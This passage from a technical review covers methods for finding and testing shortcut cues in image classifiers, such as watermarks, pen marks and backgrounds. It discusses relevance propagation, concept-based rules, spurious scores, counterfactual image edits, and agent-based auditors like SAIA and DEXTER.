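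Imperfect names can still help researchers search for filters. MILAN's developers examined networks trained on a version of ImageNet in which faces were blurred to protect privacy. They searched the descriptions for words such as "face" and "eyes", checked the filters by hand, and found 142 that responded to faces, compared with 213 in networks trained on the original pictures. In another experiment, they trained a classifier on pictures, half of which had the correct class name written in the corner. Its accuracy was 58.8 per cent on test pictures with random class names, compared with 69.9 per cent on pictures without this problem. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text for 300 of the 1,024 filters examined, and removing 13 of these recovered 4.9 of the 11.1 points lost. The researchers knew to search for "text" because they had added the words to the pictures themselves.

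## From a named concept to a suspected weakness

Once the critical filters have names, an auditor has a list of concepts, such as beaks, water, fur and pen strokes, and must decide which ones the classifier should not depend on. The auditor can't decide this by inspecting the network alone, because the weights that connect a class to a beak look just like those that connect it to a watermark.

### Does the concept belong to the class?

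A beak belongs to the class "duck" because it is part of the animal, while water only tends to appear alongside ducks. A photographer's watermark is linked to ducks only by how someone collected the pictures.

Researchers often treat accompaniments and artefacts as one category. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026), for example, contrasts intrinsic attributes, which define a class, with bias attributes, which only correlate with it. Separating accompaniments from artefacts is useful in an audit because the two kinds of shortcut fail in different places. A classifier that relies on water will keep working at most lakes, while one that relies on a watermark loses its cue as soon as the pictures come from another source. Some cues, such as the surgeons' ink around skin lesions, are hard to assign to either category.

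A concept that belongs to the class can also point to a weakness. The red wing patch is a valid sign of a red-winged blackbird, but only males have the bright patch, while females are brown and streaked. An auditor who knows this would suspect that a classifier with a critical red-patch filter misses females, but one who doesn't would approve the filter.

Almost anyone can make this judgement for everyday objects. Singla and Feizi's *Salient ImageNet* (2021) used paid online workers to build a catalogue of core and spurious visual attributes in a subset of ImageNet's training pictures. Medical images are harder to judge. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* lists patient positioning and text annotations as typical cues that have nothing to do with disease. If a filter responds to the angle of the shoulders, a layperson would probably think it was detecting anatomy,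 while a radiographer might realise that the patient was lying in bed, too ill to stand in front of the machine.

Knowledge of the subject may also help keep shortcuts out of the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four collections of COVID-19 chest X-rays with networks that each detect one kind of cue. If such a network can separate positive from negative X-rays better than chance, the cue predicts the label in that collection. The tests found shortcuts in image sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in the three collections curated by medical professionals. Four collections are too few to show that the curators' training made the difference, and the tests covered only these cues. Medical knowledge also wouldn't help someone notice a slight difference in sharpness by eye, so an auditor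 needs to know where the pictures came from and how they were processed as well.

### Shortcuts that explanations exposed

In the best-known case, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier trained on Pascal VOC, a standard collection of photographs. The classifier, an older kind that summarises small patches of a picture statistically, recognised horses well, but heatmaps for many of the horse pictures highlighted a copyright watermark instead of the animal.

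The researchers had a method for finding such patterns without reading every heatmap, which they call Spectral Relevance Analysis. It has four steps.

1. Compute a heatmap for each picture, potentially for the whole dataset.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to a common size.
3. Group similar heatmaps with spectral clustering, an algorithm that sorts items by how closely they resemble one another.
4. Use the gaps between certain numbers that the clustering produces, called eigenvalues, to judge which groups stand apart, and inspect those.

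Horses can stand anywhere in a photograph, but a watermark tends to sit in the same place, so heatmaps that highlight it look alike and form a group. To confirm the finding, the researchers removed the watermark from pictures of horses, and the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the watermark onto a picture of a car, the prediction changed to "horse". Lapuschkin and colleagues suppose that nobody had noticed the watermark in all the years that researchers had used the collection as a benchmark, although a very attentive person could have seen it. The problem could not have been discovered from test scores, because the test pictures had the watermark too.

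During the pandemic, several groups reported that their networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) found that such systems relied on confounding factors, including markings on the images and the position of the patient, instead of signs of disease. According to *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, the study combined explanation methods with generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images. Such a network can redraw a negative X-ray to resemble the positive ones in a dataset, and anything it changes may be a cue that the detection system relies on.

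The systems looked accurate but failed on X-rays from new hospitals, which supports the diagnosis but doesn't prove that any particular marking was to blame. DeGrave and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. Positive and negative X-rays came largely from different sources, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the label. They add that a good score at an outside hospital does not rule out a shortcut, because the shortcut may work there too.

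### One filter for watermarks, whiskers and webs

In both of those cases the heatmap showed where the suspicious evidence was, and a person worked out what it was. Concept Relevance Propagation, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, links the place in the picture to particular filters. It builds on an earlier technique that divides the class score among the pixels, one layer at a time. Suppose that unit $j$ in one layer has received a share $R_j$ of the score. Unit $i$ in the layer below contributed $z_{ij}$, its activation times the connecting weight, to a total input of $z_j$. It therefore receives the same proportion of the share:

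$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

In the toy network, the blackbird score of 8 splits into 6 for the red-patch filter and 2 for the plumage filter. If two thirds of the red-patch filter's input came from a lower filter for red and one third from a filter for yellow edges, those two filters receive 4 and 2. Repeating the division down to the pixels gives a heatmap whose values still add up to 8. Concept Relevance Propagation adds a switch $\delta_j$, which is 1 for the filters the auditor selects and 0 for the rest:

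$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, \delta_j\, R_j$$

With only the red-patch filter selected, the heatmap adds up to 6 and shows just the evidence that passed through that filter.

Achtibat and colleagues applied this to a photograph that a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet had correctly classified as a safe. The ordinary heatmap highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, where there was a watermark. They ranked the filters by relevance inside the band. Judging by the pictures that most activated them, the top-ranked filters seemed to detect white strokes, but the pictures in which the network relied on them most showed written characters.

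To find out how much the watermark mattered, they set the 20 most relevant filters to zero, one after another, and recorded the network's confidence in its four leading classes. The filters had helped, but the network could still recognise the safe by other features. An auditor who had stopped at the heatmap would have greatly overstated how much the network depended on the watermark in this picture.

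They then took one of these filters, number 361, and looked for every class in which it was highly relevant. The classes included "whistle", "mop", "screw", "mosquito net" and "can opener", and their pictures carried similar watermarks, some so faint that they are hard to see. The heatmaps for filter 361 confirmed that the network was using the lettering. But the filter was also relevant for "puma" and "spider web", where it responded to whiskers and webs.

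An auditor therefore cannot mark a filter as good or bad for the whole network. Filter 361 is a shortcut for "mop" but a legitimate detector for "puma", so deleting it might repair "mop" and damage "puma". Achtibat and colleagues suggest correcting individual classes instead. In another VGG-16, they found a group of filters that all responded to buttons and keys. The filters for round buttons counted in favour of "remote control" and against "laptop", while a filter for keyboard layouts did the reverse. If an auditor had named them all "buttons", the list would not have shown these opposite effects.

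### Graffiti and bird feeders

Most ImageNet classifiers have learned from the same pictures, so a shortcut in one may well appear in others. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) searched ImageNet for these shared shortcuts. It used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of activations that vary most across a set of pictures, and visualised the components. Later papers credit this search with finding, among other shortcuts, graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird".

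To confirm a shortcut, Neuhaus and colleagues showed that the cue alone could trigger the class. For example, a classifier should not label a picture of graffiti "freight car" when there is no train in it. The test is demanding because it uses new photographs, and it needs no changes to the network. They collected such pictures in a dataset called Spurious ImageNet, which anyone can use to measure how strongly another ImageNet classifier relies on the same cues. They also offer a repair, SpuFix, that needs no retraining.

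*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* looked for the same kind of shortcut inside a vision transformer. The study used seven classes from the earlier search, with one picture per class that contained the known cue, and traced which features most influenced the class score, layer by layer. The transformer's "freight car" feature drew on three features in the previous layer, which responded to graffiti, containers and wheels.

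They then switched off the one suspicious feature for each class and measured the repair by the AUC for separating pictures that show the class from pictures that show only the cue. The average AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ordinary ImageNet accuracy went from 84.9 to 84.8 per cent. SpuFix, which analyses all the training pictures of a class, reached 0.917. Features found in seven single pictures therefore did almost as well, although the researchers already knew which cue they were looking for.

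### Rules that pick out suspects

An auditor who checked only the five most important concepts for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would have to make 5,000 judgements. Several recent methods replace most of this work with a rule.

The most direct approach is to list in advance which concepts are valid for the task and which are spurious. In SemanticLens, the system of Dreyer and colleagues, a foundation model trained on pictures and text turns each neuron into a vector of numbers representing what the neuron responds to. The foundation model can also turn text into vectors in the same space, so software can compare every neuron with the listed concepts. Neurons that match a spurious concept, or nothing on either list, become suspects. Dreyer and colleagues say the analysis can run without a human in the loop, although someone has to write the lists first, and the foundation model must have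 learned enough about the subject to distinguish, say, a pen stroke from a catheter.

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, let a language model make the judgement. They use CLIP to find a direction in the classifier's activations for each of 150 to 300 concepts, then erase different combinations of those concepts. An abductive explanation is a set of concepts that preserves the prediction when all the others are erased. A contrastive explanation is a set whose erasure changes the prediction. Both sets are minimal, meaning that no concept can be removed from the set without losing that property. These are versions of the sufficient and necessary sets of filters described earlier, with named concepts instead of numbered filters.

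One picture can have thousands of such explanations, but a few tend to recur. In most of the cases the researchers examined, ten or fewer explanations covered every picture in a group, such as all the correctly classified cats. The language model, Gemini 3 Pro, sorted the vocabulary into concepts relevant and irrelevant to the class. An explanation counted as fully plausible if the concepts present in the picture were all relevant and those that counted as negatively present were all irrelevant. It counted as fully implausible if the reverse was true.

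More of the classifiers' explanations were plausible than implausible, but a substantial share were only partly plausible. Canizales and colleagues give water in pictures of ships as an example of a cue that accompanies the class without defining it. The most common explanations for satellite images of farmland included "fairy" and "coal", and one for lakes mistaken for forest combined "smoke", "rat" and "duck". No satellite image shows a rat, so the name must be wrong even if the direction it refers to does affect the prediction. VGG-19 had the least plausible explanations, and the researchers suspect that the problem may lie in the translation between VGG-19 and CLIP, not in the classifier. A suspected weakness found with this method could therefore be a real weakness in the classifier or an error in the naming.

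*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* uses statistics in place of meaning. It trains a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates the computation of a transformer's layers. The strength of the connection from feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ follows from the transcoder's weights:

$$w_{s \to t} = \Big\langle \sum_{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,l},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle$$

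The sum describes what feature $s$ adds to the layers in between, $W_{\text{enc}}^{t}$ describes what activates feature $t$, and their product is large when the two match. Since some features have strong connections but are almost never active together, the method multiplies the strength of each connection by the share of pictures in which both features are active. The paper calls the resulting map of connections a global concept circuit.

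To check that these connections matter, the researchers replaced the ten most strongly connected concepts for each of 50 classes with their average values. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60 to 22 per cent, while replacing random concepts did not reduce it. They then marked concepts as spurious if they were strongly connected to a class but rarely appeared in its pictures, which came from three collections. They classed strongly connected concepts that appeared often as causal, and weakly connected ones that appeared often as uninformative.

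The rule picked out graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird." The paper presents only these two classes, and both shortcuts were already known from the search by Neuhaus and colleagues. The rule can also misclassify concepts, which matters for audits. If most photographs of ships in all three collections show water, the rule will count water as a causal concept. It could also count a proper but rarely visible feature, such as the underside of a wing, as spurious. The rule works best for cues that strongly affect the network but appear in only a small share of a class's pictures, and many things that accompany an object appear more often than that.

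### Learning from the mistakes

Vitry and colleagues look for possible shortcuts in the pictures a classifier gets wrong. They reason that a missed waterbird still has its beak and webbed feet, so the picture probably lacks the shortcut, such as a background of open sea. A picture of a landbird mistaken for a waterbird probably contains the shortcut but lacks the waterbird's features.

The method needs correct class labels but no record of which pictures contain the cue. It first breaks the activations for each predicted class into a small number of concepts, ten in the experiments on photographs. For each mistake, it calculates how the activations $a$ would have to change to reduce the error $L$, and moves them in that direction while leaving the network's weights alone:

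$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a L$$

Here $d$ sets the size of the step. The method then checks which concepts the step has switched on or off. Write $E_{\text{miss}}$ for the share of missed pictures in which the step switches a concept on, minus the share in which it switches it off. Write $E_{\text{false}}$ for the share of false alarms in which the step switches the concept off, minus the share in which it switches it on. The concept's bias score is the average of the two:

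$$S = \frac{E_{\text{miss}} + E_{\text{false}}}{2}$$

Suppose a network misses 40 waterbirds, and the step adds "open sea" in 30 of them. It also mistakes 20 landbirds for waterbirds, and the step removes "open sea" in 12. The score is the average of the two fractions, (0.75 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.675. Vitry and colleagues treat anything above 0.55 as suspect. On Waterbirds, the example patches for concepts above this threshold were on average more than 80 per cent background. An image classifier used to suggest names for the concepts produced "bamboo" for landbirds and "wave" and "sea" for waterbirds.

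On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise blond hair, and the known shortcut was gender. The suspected concepts had only a weak statistical relation with gender and seemed to capture the shape and length of the hair. Hair shape and length could partly stand in for gender, which the method cannot easily represent because it works from small image patches.

This paper and *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* both tested whether removing the suspect concepts improves accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. As a control, both also removed the same number of random concepts.

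| Test and method | Network | Worst-group accuracy, unaltered | Suspect concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, concept circuits | CLIP | 48% | 71% | 22% |
| Waterbirds, mistakes | ResNet-18 | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| Blond hair, mistakes | ResNet-50 | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |

The controls make it unlikely that removing arbitrary concepts would have helped, although the results of random removal for blond hair varied widely between runs. Accuracy elsewhere fell only slightly. With concept circuits, it fell from 98 to 95 per cent on landbirds in front of land, and overall accuracy for blond hair fell by less than half a point. On coloured digits, a third test, Vitry and colleagues report mixed results from removing suspected concepts.

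The repair with concept circuits began from training pictures already sorted into water and land backgrounds, so it did not discover the shortcut it removed. The method that uses mistakes did not need this sorting, which makes it better evidence that software can find a shortcut nobody has labelled. But the researchers chose the threshold of 0.55 on datasets where they knew the answer, and they report only that no concept in an unbiased digit classifier scored above 0.7. The method could therefore wrongly flag concepts that score between 0.55 and 0.7.

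The method also depends on the classifier making mistakes. If the classifier scores 99 per cent because nearly all the test pictures contain the shortcut, few will reveal it. Vitry and colleagues suggest adding deliberately difficult pictures or pictures from another source, but an auditor would have to guess what kind. Some networks also miss a waterbird because its beak is hidden. The step would then add "beak", making a valid concept look more suspicious.

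### Looking outside the object

In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025; journal version April 2026), Kang, Anzaku and colleagues test image patches instead of concepts. They remove one patch at a time and record how far the network's confidence in the correct class falls. The vision transformers they studied use 196 patches per picture and can still run when one is missing, so there is no need to choose a replacement value, as there is when ablating filters.

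They then compare the patches inside a human-drawn box around the object with those outside it. Write $\Delta_k$ for the fall in confidence when patch $k$ is missing. The index they recommend is

$$\text{index} = \frac{\max_{k\ \text{outside}} \Delta_k}{\max_{k\ \text{inside}} \Delta_k}$$

and a value above 1 marks the picture as suspect. If the most influential patch outside the box lowers confidence by 6 points and the most influential one inside lowers it by 4, the index is 1.5.

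Kang and colleagues computed the index for nearly 39,000 ImageNet pictures and three transformers with the same architecture but different training. For pictures that all three classified correctly, the average was 0.64 after ordinary training with labels, and 0.35 and 0.68 after two methods that first train the network without labels. Training therefore seems to affect how far a network looks beyond the object. For pictures that at least one network got wrong, the averages were higher, from 0.83 to 0.94.

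High values led the researchers to the watermarks described above. But in all three networks, the classes with the highest averages among correctly classified pictures were "ping-pong ball", "puck" and "space bar". A ping-pong ball may occupy a single patch, so the network relies on the players and the table. Pictures labelled "space bar" look almost the same as pictures labelled "typewriter keyboard". After examining several hundred pictures, the researchers also found boxes that people had drawn around the wrong thing. Only some of these cases would count as weaknesses of the classifier, so a person still has to sort them.

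Networks trained to recognise breast masses in mammograms sometimes gave weight to tissue outside the breast. The paper shows examples but does not test whether this caused wrong predictions. The researchers also acknowledge that they have not validated the index against pictures with known shortcuts.

A low index does not rule out bias in a classifier either. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes an X-ray system by Bassi and Attux whose heatmaps highlighted the parts of the lungs that radiologists considered important, but the experiments still showed a bias from the database. A difference in contrast or sharpness affects the whole image, including the lungs, so no box can separate it from the evidence of disease.

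Each rule needs information that somebody has to supply, and that information determines which shortcuts the rule can find. The table applies the rules to the X-ray classifier that relies on pen marks.

| Rule for a suspect | Pen marks become suspect if | The rule misses them if |
|---|---|---|
| Matches a list of spurious concepts, or no list (Dreyer and colleagues) | the auditor lists pen marks, or inspects the unmatched parts | the foundation model confuses ink with a valid medical sign |
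| A language model calls it irrelevant (Canizales and colleagues) | "pen mark" is in the vocabulary | the vocabulary has no such term |
| Strong connection, but rare in the class (*"World Knowledge" in the Weights*) | most X-rays of the disease in the comparison set have no marks | the whole comparison set comes from the hospital that marks its films |
| Corrections add it to misses and remove it from false alarms (Vitry and colleagues) | the classifier misses enough unmarked patients and raises enough false alarms on marked ones | marks and disease coincide so closely that mistakes are rare |
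| More influence outside the box than inside (Kang and colleagues) | the marks lie outside the box around the lungs | the doctor drew on the lungs |

An auditor could run several of the rules on the same classifier, since the rules fail for different reasons. But an auditor who has pictures from only one hospital, and doesn't know that doctors there write on the films, could run all five and find no weakness.

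### Why the successes give no detection rate

These cases show that explanations can expose real shortcuts. The horse watermark and the COVID-19 classifiers are the most persuasive cases, because in both the researchers found something the dataset builders had overlooked. Whoever checked the pictures also seems to have missed the watermarks behind filter 361.

None of the cases shows how often an audit succeeds. Researchers write up the shortcuts they find and have little reason to publish an audit that found nothing. If 20 teams each inspect a classifier with a hidden flaw and one of them finds it, a reader of the literature will see the one success and none of the 19 failures.

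Much of the recent work also starts from shortcuts that were already known. Concept circuits recovered two entries from an existing search, and the residual replacement model examined seven. Waterbirds, the blond-hair task and the coloured digits are standard tests because their shortcuts are familiar. Checking a new method against known shortcuts is sensible, since researchers can tell whether it works. But someone who expects graffiti will recognise a graffiti feature more readily than someone looking through thousands of unlabelled features, and a researcher can stop adjusting the method when the expected answer appears. The token index comes closer to an open search, but nobody knows how many of the suspected weaknesses it finds are real.

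The known shortcuts are also easy to name. People can see graffiti, bird feeders and watermarks, at least once a heatmap highlights them. The differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx are much harder to see, and the features from which networks predict a patient's race still have no name. A collection of published successes will contain few shortcuts that are hard to see or name, even if they are common, because people have to recognise a shortcut before they can write about it. To measure a detection rate, researchers need classifiers whose flaws they know and the auditors do not. They can create these by planting the flaws themselves.

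## Testing a suspicion by changing the image or the model

Researchers who plant a flaw in a classifier still have to check that the network learned it, because the network may have found other ways to separate the classes. An auditor who suspects a flaw needs the same kind of check. If a heatmap highlights pen marks, the marks go along with the prediction. But doctors may write mostly on the X-rays of the sickest patients, and the classifier might have recognised those patients from their lungs alone. Only adding or removing the marks while leaving everything else unchanged can settle this. Ablating the pen-mark filter tests the role of that filter, which may respond to more than pen marks.

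*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes the ideal edit as a minimal but meaningful change that alters the classifier's decision, and notes that the qualities of a good edit can conflict. For example, the smallest change that flips a prediction is often faint noise that means nothing to a person.

### The spurious score

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turned this kind of test into a number. Write $f(x)$ for the class that the classifier predicts for picture $x$, and $x + c$ for the same picture with cue $c$ added. The spurious score for cue $c$ and class $j$ is

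$$\text{score}(c, j) = P\big(f(x + c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

It is the share of pictures that switch to class $j$ when someone adds the cue, counting only pictures that lacked the cue and that the classifier had put in another class.

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 X-rays without pen marks, and the classifier labels 200 of them "disease". The auditor excludes those 200 because adding marks cannot switch them to a label they already have. The auditor then draws marks on the other 800, and 720 change to "disease". The score is 720 / 800 = 0.90.

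Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class. They counted a network as spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of these cues, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. These cut-offs suit an experiment that needs clear cases. In an audit, a score of 0.3 would already be serious, because ink alone would have changed the result for 240 of the 800 patients.

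The auditor also needs a control, such as a plain grey smudge of the same size. If adding the smudge changed the classifier's prediction on 700 of the 800 X-rays, the classifier would be reacting to almost any foreign object on the film. The auditor would then have to forecast failures at other hospitals from stickers and jewellery as well as ink.

A low score does not show that the model ignores the cue, because the score only measures the effect of adding it. A classifier might predict "disease" only when it finds both cloudy lungs and ink marks. Adding ink to the X-rays of healthy patients would not change its predictions, so the score would be close to zero. Yet the classifier would miss every sick patient at a hospital where nobody writes on the films. The auditor would discover this only by erasing marks from the X-rays of sick patients. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested both changes,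 removing the watermark from pictures of horses and pasting it onto a car.

### Painting a blackbird

Tariq and colleagues tested their bird classifier by hand on one photograph, which it had labelled "red-winged blackbird" with 99.9 per cent probability. Their method listed the filters whose activation would have to rise for the answer to become "bronzed cowbird". The top three respond to the cowbird's red eye (filter 15), a bluish tinge on its wings (filter 158) and a black neck (filter 297). Both species have a black neck, so the researchers painted the other two features onto the blackbird.

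| Edit to the photograph | Result |
|---|---|
| Eye colour changed | still not "bronzed cowbird" |
| Bluish patch added to the wing | "bronzed cowbird", 53% |
| Both | "bronzed cowbird", 82% |

The eye colour seems not to matter by itself, yet it adds 29 points once the wing is blue. Softmax can account for this, because adding a fixed amount to the score of one class multiplies the odds of that class by a fixed factor. The odds of "cowbird" are about 1.1 at 53 per cent and about 4.6 at 82 per cent, so the eye colour multiplied them by about four. In the original photograph "cowbird" had at most about 0.1 per cent. The same effect there would have raised it to about 0.4 per cent, and the answer would have stayed "blackbird". It is better to record the scores, because an auditor who records only whether the class changes would dismiss a cue that affects every prediction a little.

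The edits support the names of filters 15 and 158, but they come from one photograph and have no control. A green patch on the wing might also have reduced the evidence for a blackbird. If the blue paint covered part of the red patch, the edit removed evidence for one species while adding evidence for the other.

### The branches that nobody removed

In a second photograph, the classifier mistook a red-winged blackbird for a myrtle warbler, giving the wrong label a probability of 92 per cent. Filter 504 was the most active of the filters that were enough to keep this prediction, and it responded to the area around the tree branches in the background. In the three warbler pictures that activated it most, the filter was also active where there were branches. Tariq and colleagues called the filter unreliable.

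Their method also found 13 filters whose activation would have to rise for the classifier to give the right answer. Raising them made the classifier answer "red-winged blackbird" at 91 per cent. This is weak evidence, because the researchers had trained the method to find changes that produce the chosen class. But two of the filters, 44 and 131, pointed to a red patch on the wing, and this bird's patch was orange. When the researchers made the patch red, the classifier gave the right answer at 96 per cent.

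They conclude that the classifier made the mistake because it gave too much weight to the branches and because the patch was not properly red, but they tested only the second explanation.

| Wing patch | Branches left in | Branches removed |
|---|---|---|
| Orange, as photographed | "myrtle warbler", 92% | not tested |
| Changed to red | "red-winged blackbird", 96% | not tested |

With the patch red, the classifier was correct even though the branches were still in the picture. The branches may have contributed to the error when the patch was orange, or they may have had no effect. The high activation of filter 504 does not show which, because a very active filter can have a small weight for the class.

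Replacing the branches with plain sky and leaving the patch orange would have directly tested the suspicion that the branches caused the error. Separately, switching off filter 504 with the branches still there would have tested whether the filter's name was accurate. If each change corrected the prediction on its own, the branches probably affected the prediction through the filter. If only switching off the filter corrected it, the filter was probably responding to something else in the picture. To learn whether branches are a general problem, the auditor could paste them behind other birds and calculate a spurious score for "myrtle warbler".

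Kim, Oh and colleagues, in *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space*, did edit the background in a similar case. Their classifier, built on CLIP, had mistaken a hippopotamus for a rhinoceros. To find out what would correct it, they worked with the list of numbers $z$ by which CLIP represents the picture. For each concept $c$ in a vocabulary they calculated a direction $v_c$, which is the difference between CLIP's numbers for a phrase with the concept, such as "a photo of striped object", and for "a photo of object". They then looked for weights $w_c$, as small and as few as possible, so that the classifier would give the right answer for

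$$z' = z + \sum_c w_c\, v_c$$

The largest positive weight was for "water" and the largest negative weight was for "field". When the researchers used image-editing software to put water behind the animal, the prediction changed to "hippopotamus". A possible explanation is that most of the rhinoceroses in the training pictures stood in fields, while many of the hippopotamuses were in water.

This is much better evidence of a background shortcut than the activation of filter 504, although it also comes from a single picture. The edit removed the field and added water at the same time. A picture of a hippopotamus on a concrete floor would have shown whether the change in the classifier's output required water or only the removal of the field. These two possibilities lead to different forecasts of how the classifier would perform in a zoo.

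### Letting an agent run the experiments

Testing every suspicion by hand takes time, and people tend to stop after the first edit that works. MAIA, a system from 2024, automated this testing with a language model agent that can write and run its own experiments. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) extended MAIA into SAIA, which also checks its own conclusions. The user gives SAIA a classifier and a class, such as "teddy bear", and it proceeds as follows.

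1. It retrieves the photographs that score highest for the class and proposes cues that the classifier might be using.
2. It writes code to test these proposals, by generating new pictures or editing existing ones and recording how the classifier scores them.
3. When it reaches a conclusion, a second copy of the language model writes descriptions of ten pictures that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten that should score low. All of them contain the object, but only the first ten contain the cue.
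4. An image generator draws the pictures and the classifier scores them. If the average scores of the two sets are far enough apart, SAIA stops. Otherwise it looks for what the high-scoring pictures have in common and starts again.

In one run, SAIA first concluded that a classifier preferred teddy bears in educational settings. The check showed that the highest scores went to pictures of children playing with the bear, so SAIA revised its conclusion. Most runs end after two to four rounds. A run that reaches the limit of ten rounds takes up to about three hours and costs about $3.

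To measure how well this works, Li and colleagues built 130 models with known cues of 18 types, including colours, materials, settings and the age or gender of a person in the picture. They did not train these models to have a flaw. Each one combines two existing networks, one that detects the object and another that checks for the cue. If $O(x)$ is the detector's score for the object in picture $x$, the combined model returns

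$$s(x) = \begin{cases} O(x) & \text{if the cue is present} \\ (1-\alpha)\,O(x) & \text{if it is absent} \end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the model depends on the cue. (The paper describes the discount as multiplication by $\alpha$, but also says that a higher $\alpha$ means stronger reliance, which requires $1-\alpha$.) With $\alpha$ at 0.9, a bird that scores 0.8 on a beach would score only 0.08 in a forest.

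The main measure is the predictiveness score, the share of 20 new pictures for which the agent's description of the cue correctly predicts a high or low score. According to the description, ten of the pictures should score high and ten should score low. If nine of the first ten score high and seven of the second ten score low, predictiveness is 16 / 20 = 0.8. Guessing would give about 0.5. SAIA's average predictiveness rose as it revised its conclusions, approaching the average for a correct description of the cue. It was clearly higher than the averages for an agent like MAIA and for a method that only looks at the highest-scoring photographs.

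This comparison favours SAIA somewhat, because SAIA revises its answer until the answer passes a very similar test. But on each model, Li and colleagues also ran ten agents without self-checking and kept the most predictive answer. SAIA still did better, so choosing the best of several attempts does not fully explain its advantage.

In a second measure, GPT-4 received the correct description of each model, along with one answer from SAIA and one from a rival method, and selected the answer closer to the correct description. With strong cues, it selected SAIA's answer between 59 and 62 per cent of the time, depending on the rival. Equally good methods would each be selected 50 per cent of the time, so the improvement is real but modest. The comparison also does not show whether either answer was right. Li and colleagues do not report how often SAIA identified the cue in the 130 models.

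They do report this for ten further models with two cues each. Five give a full score only if both cues are present, for example if a bench is wooden and on a beach, and the other five do so if either cue is present.

| Models | Agent | Found both cues | Found one | Found neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues needed | SAIA | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Both cues needed | MAIA | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
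| Either cue enough | SAIA | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Either cue enough | MAIA | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The "either" models are hard for the same reason as interchangeable filters. If an agent starts with a wooden bench on a beach and changes only the wood to metal or only the beach to a city, the remaining cue keeps the score high. Each test makes it seem that the model doesn't use the cue that was changed, so the agent has to change both at once to reveal them. Only one of SAIA's four failures fits Li and colleagues' suggestion that it stops after finding one cue. For the bench model, SAIA concluded that the classifier preferred "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings", which confuses the cues with things that tend to accompany them.

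Trained networks may be more like the "either" models, since they usually have several kinds of evidence for a class. The assembled models are also easier because their cues act almost like a switch, and a short phrase can describe nearly all of them, since the second network needs such a phrase to look for them.

### What SAIA found in CLIP and YOLOv8

Li and colleagues also tried SAIA on CLIP and YOLOv8, two networks with no planted cues. They tested YOLOv8, which finds objects in pictures, as a detector for self-driving cars. To check the findings, they selected real photographs with and without each suspected cue.

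| Object and suspected cue | Average score in generated pictures, with cue / without | Average score in real photographs, with cue / without |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP: teacher, in a classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP: scientist, in a traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| YOLOv8: biker, from behind or at an angle | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8: pedestrian, with a crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

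All the differences go in the same direction in real photographs as in generated pictures, but their sizes change a lot. The gap for teachers shrinks from 0.05 to 0.02, and another difference found in CLIP, involving wine glasses, nearly disappears, falling from 0.06 to 0.01. The gap for pedestrians doubles. Experiments on generated pictures were therefore useful for finding cues worth checking, but they gave poor estimates of how much those cues matter.

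The pedestrian result is the most worrying, because a car also needs to detect people who cross the road elsewhere. However, the researchers selected real photographs instead of editing them, so this check shows only an association between crosswalks and detection. People on crosswalks may be easier to detect because they are closer to the camera or less often hidden behind parked cars. Erasing the crosswalk from the same photographs would test whether the crosswalk itself matters. It is less clear that CLIP has a weakness at all, because a laboratory does make the phrase "a picture of a scientist" fit better.

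### Pictures that the classifier prefers

Unlike SAIA, which starts from photographs, DEXTER (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) needs only the classifier. A language model fills in the blanks in a sentence, an image generator draws the result, and the classifier scores the drawing. DEXTER then adjusts the input to the language model so that its next choice of words should produce a higher score. After about ten minutes, it has a description of images that score highly for that class. Another AI model then captions 50 of the pictures and summarises the captions to produce a report on possible biases.

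In *Salient ImageNet*, annotators marked all five of the classifier's most active features for "dog sled" as spurious, and none of the five included a sled. DEXTER's pictures of these features were a closer match to the regions the classifier used than an earlier method's pictures were.

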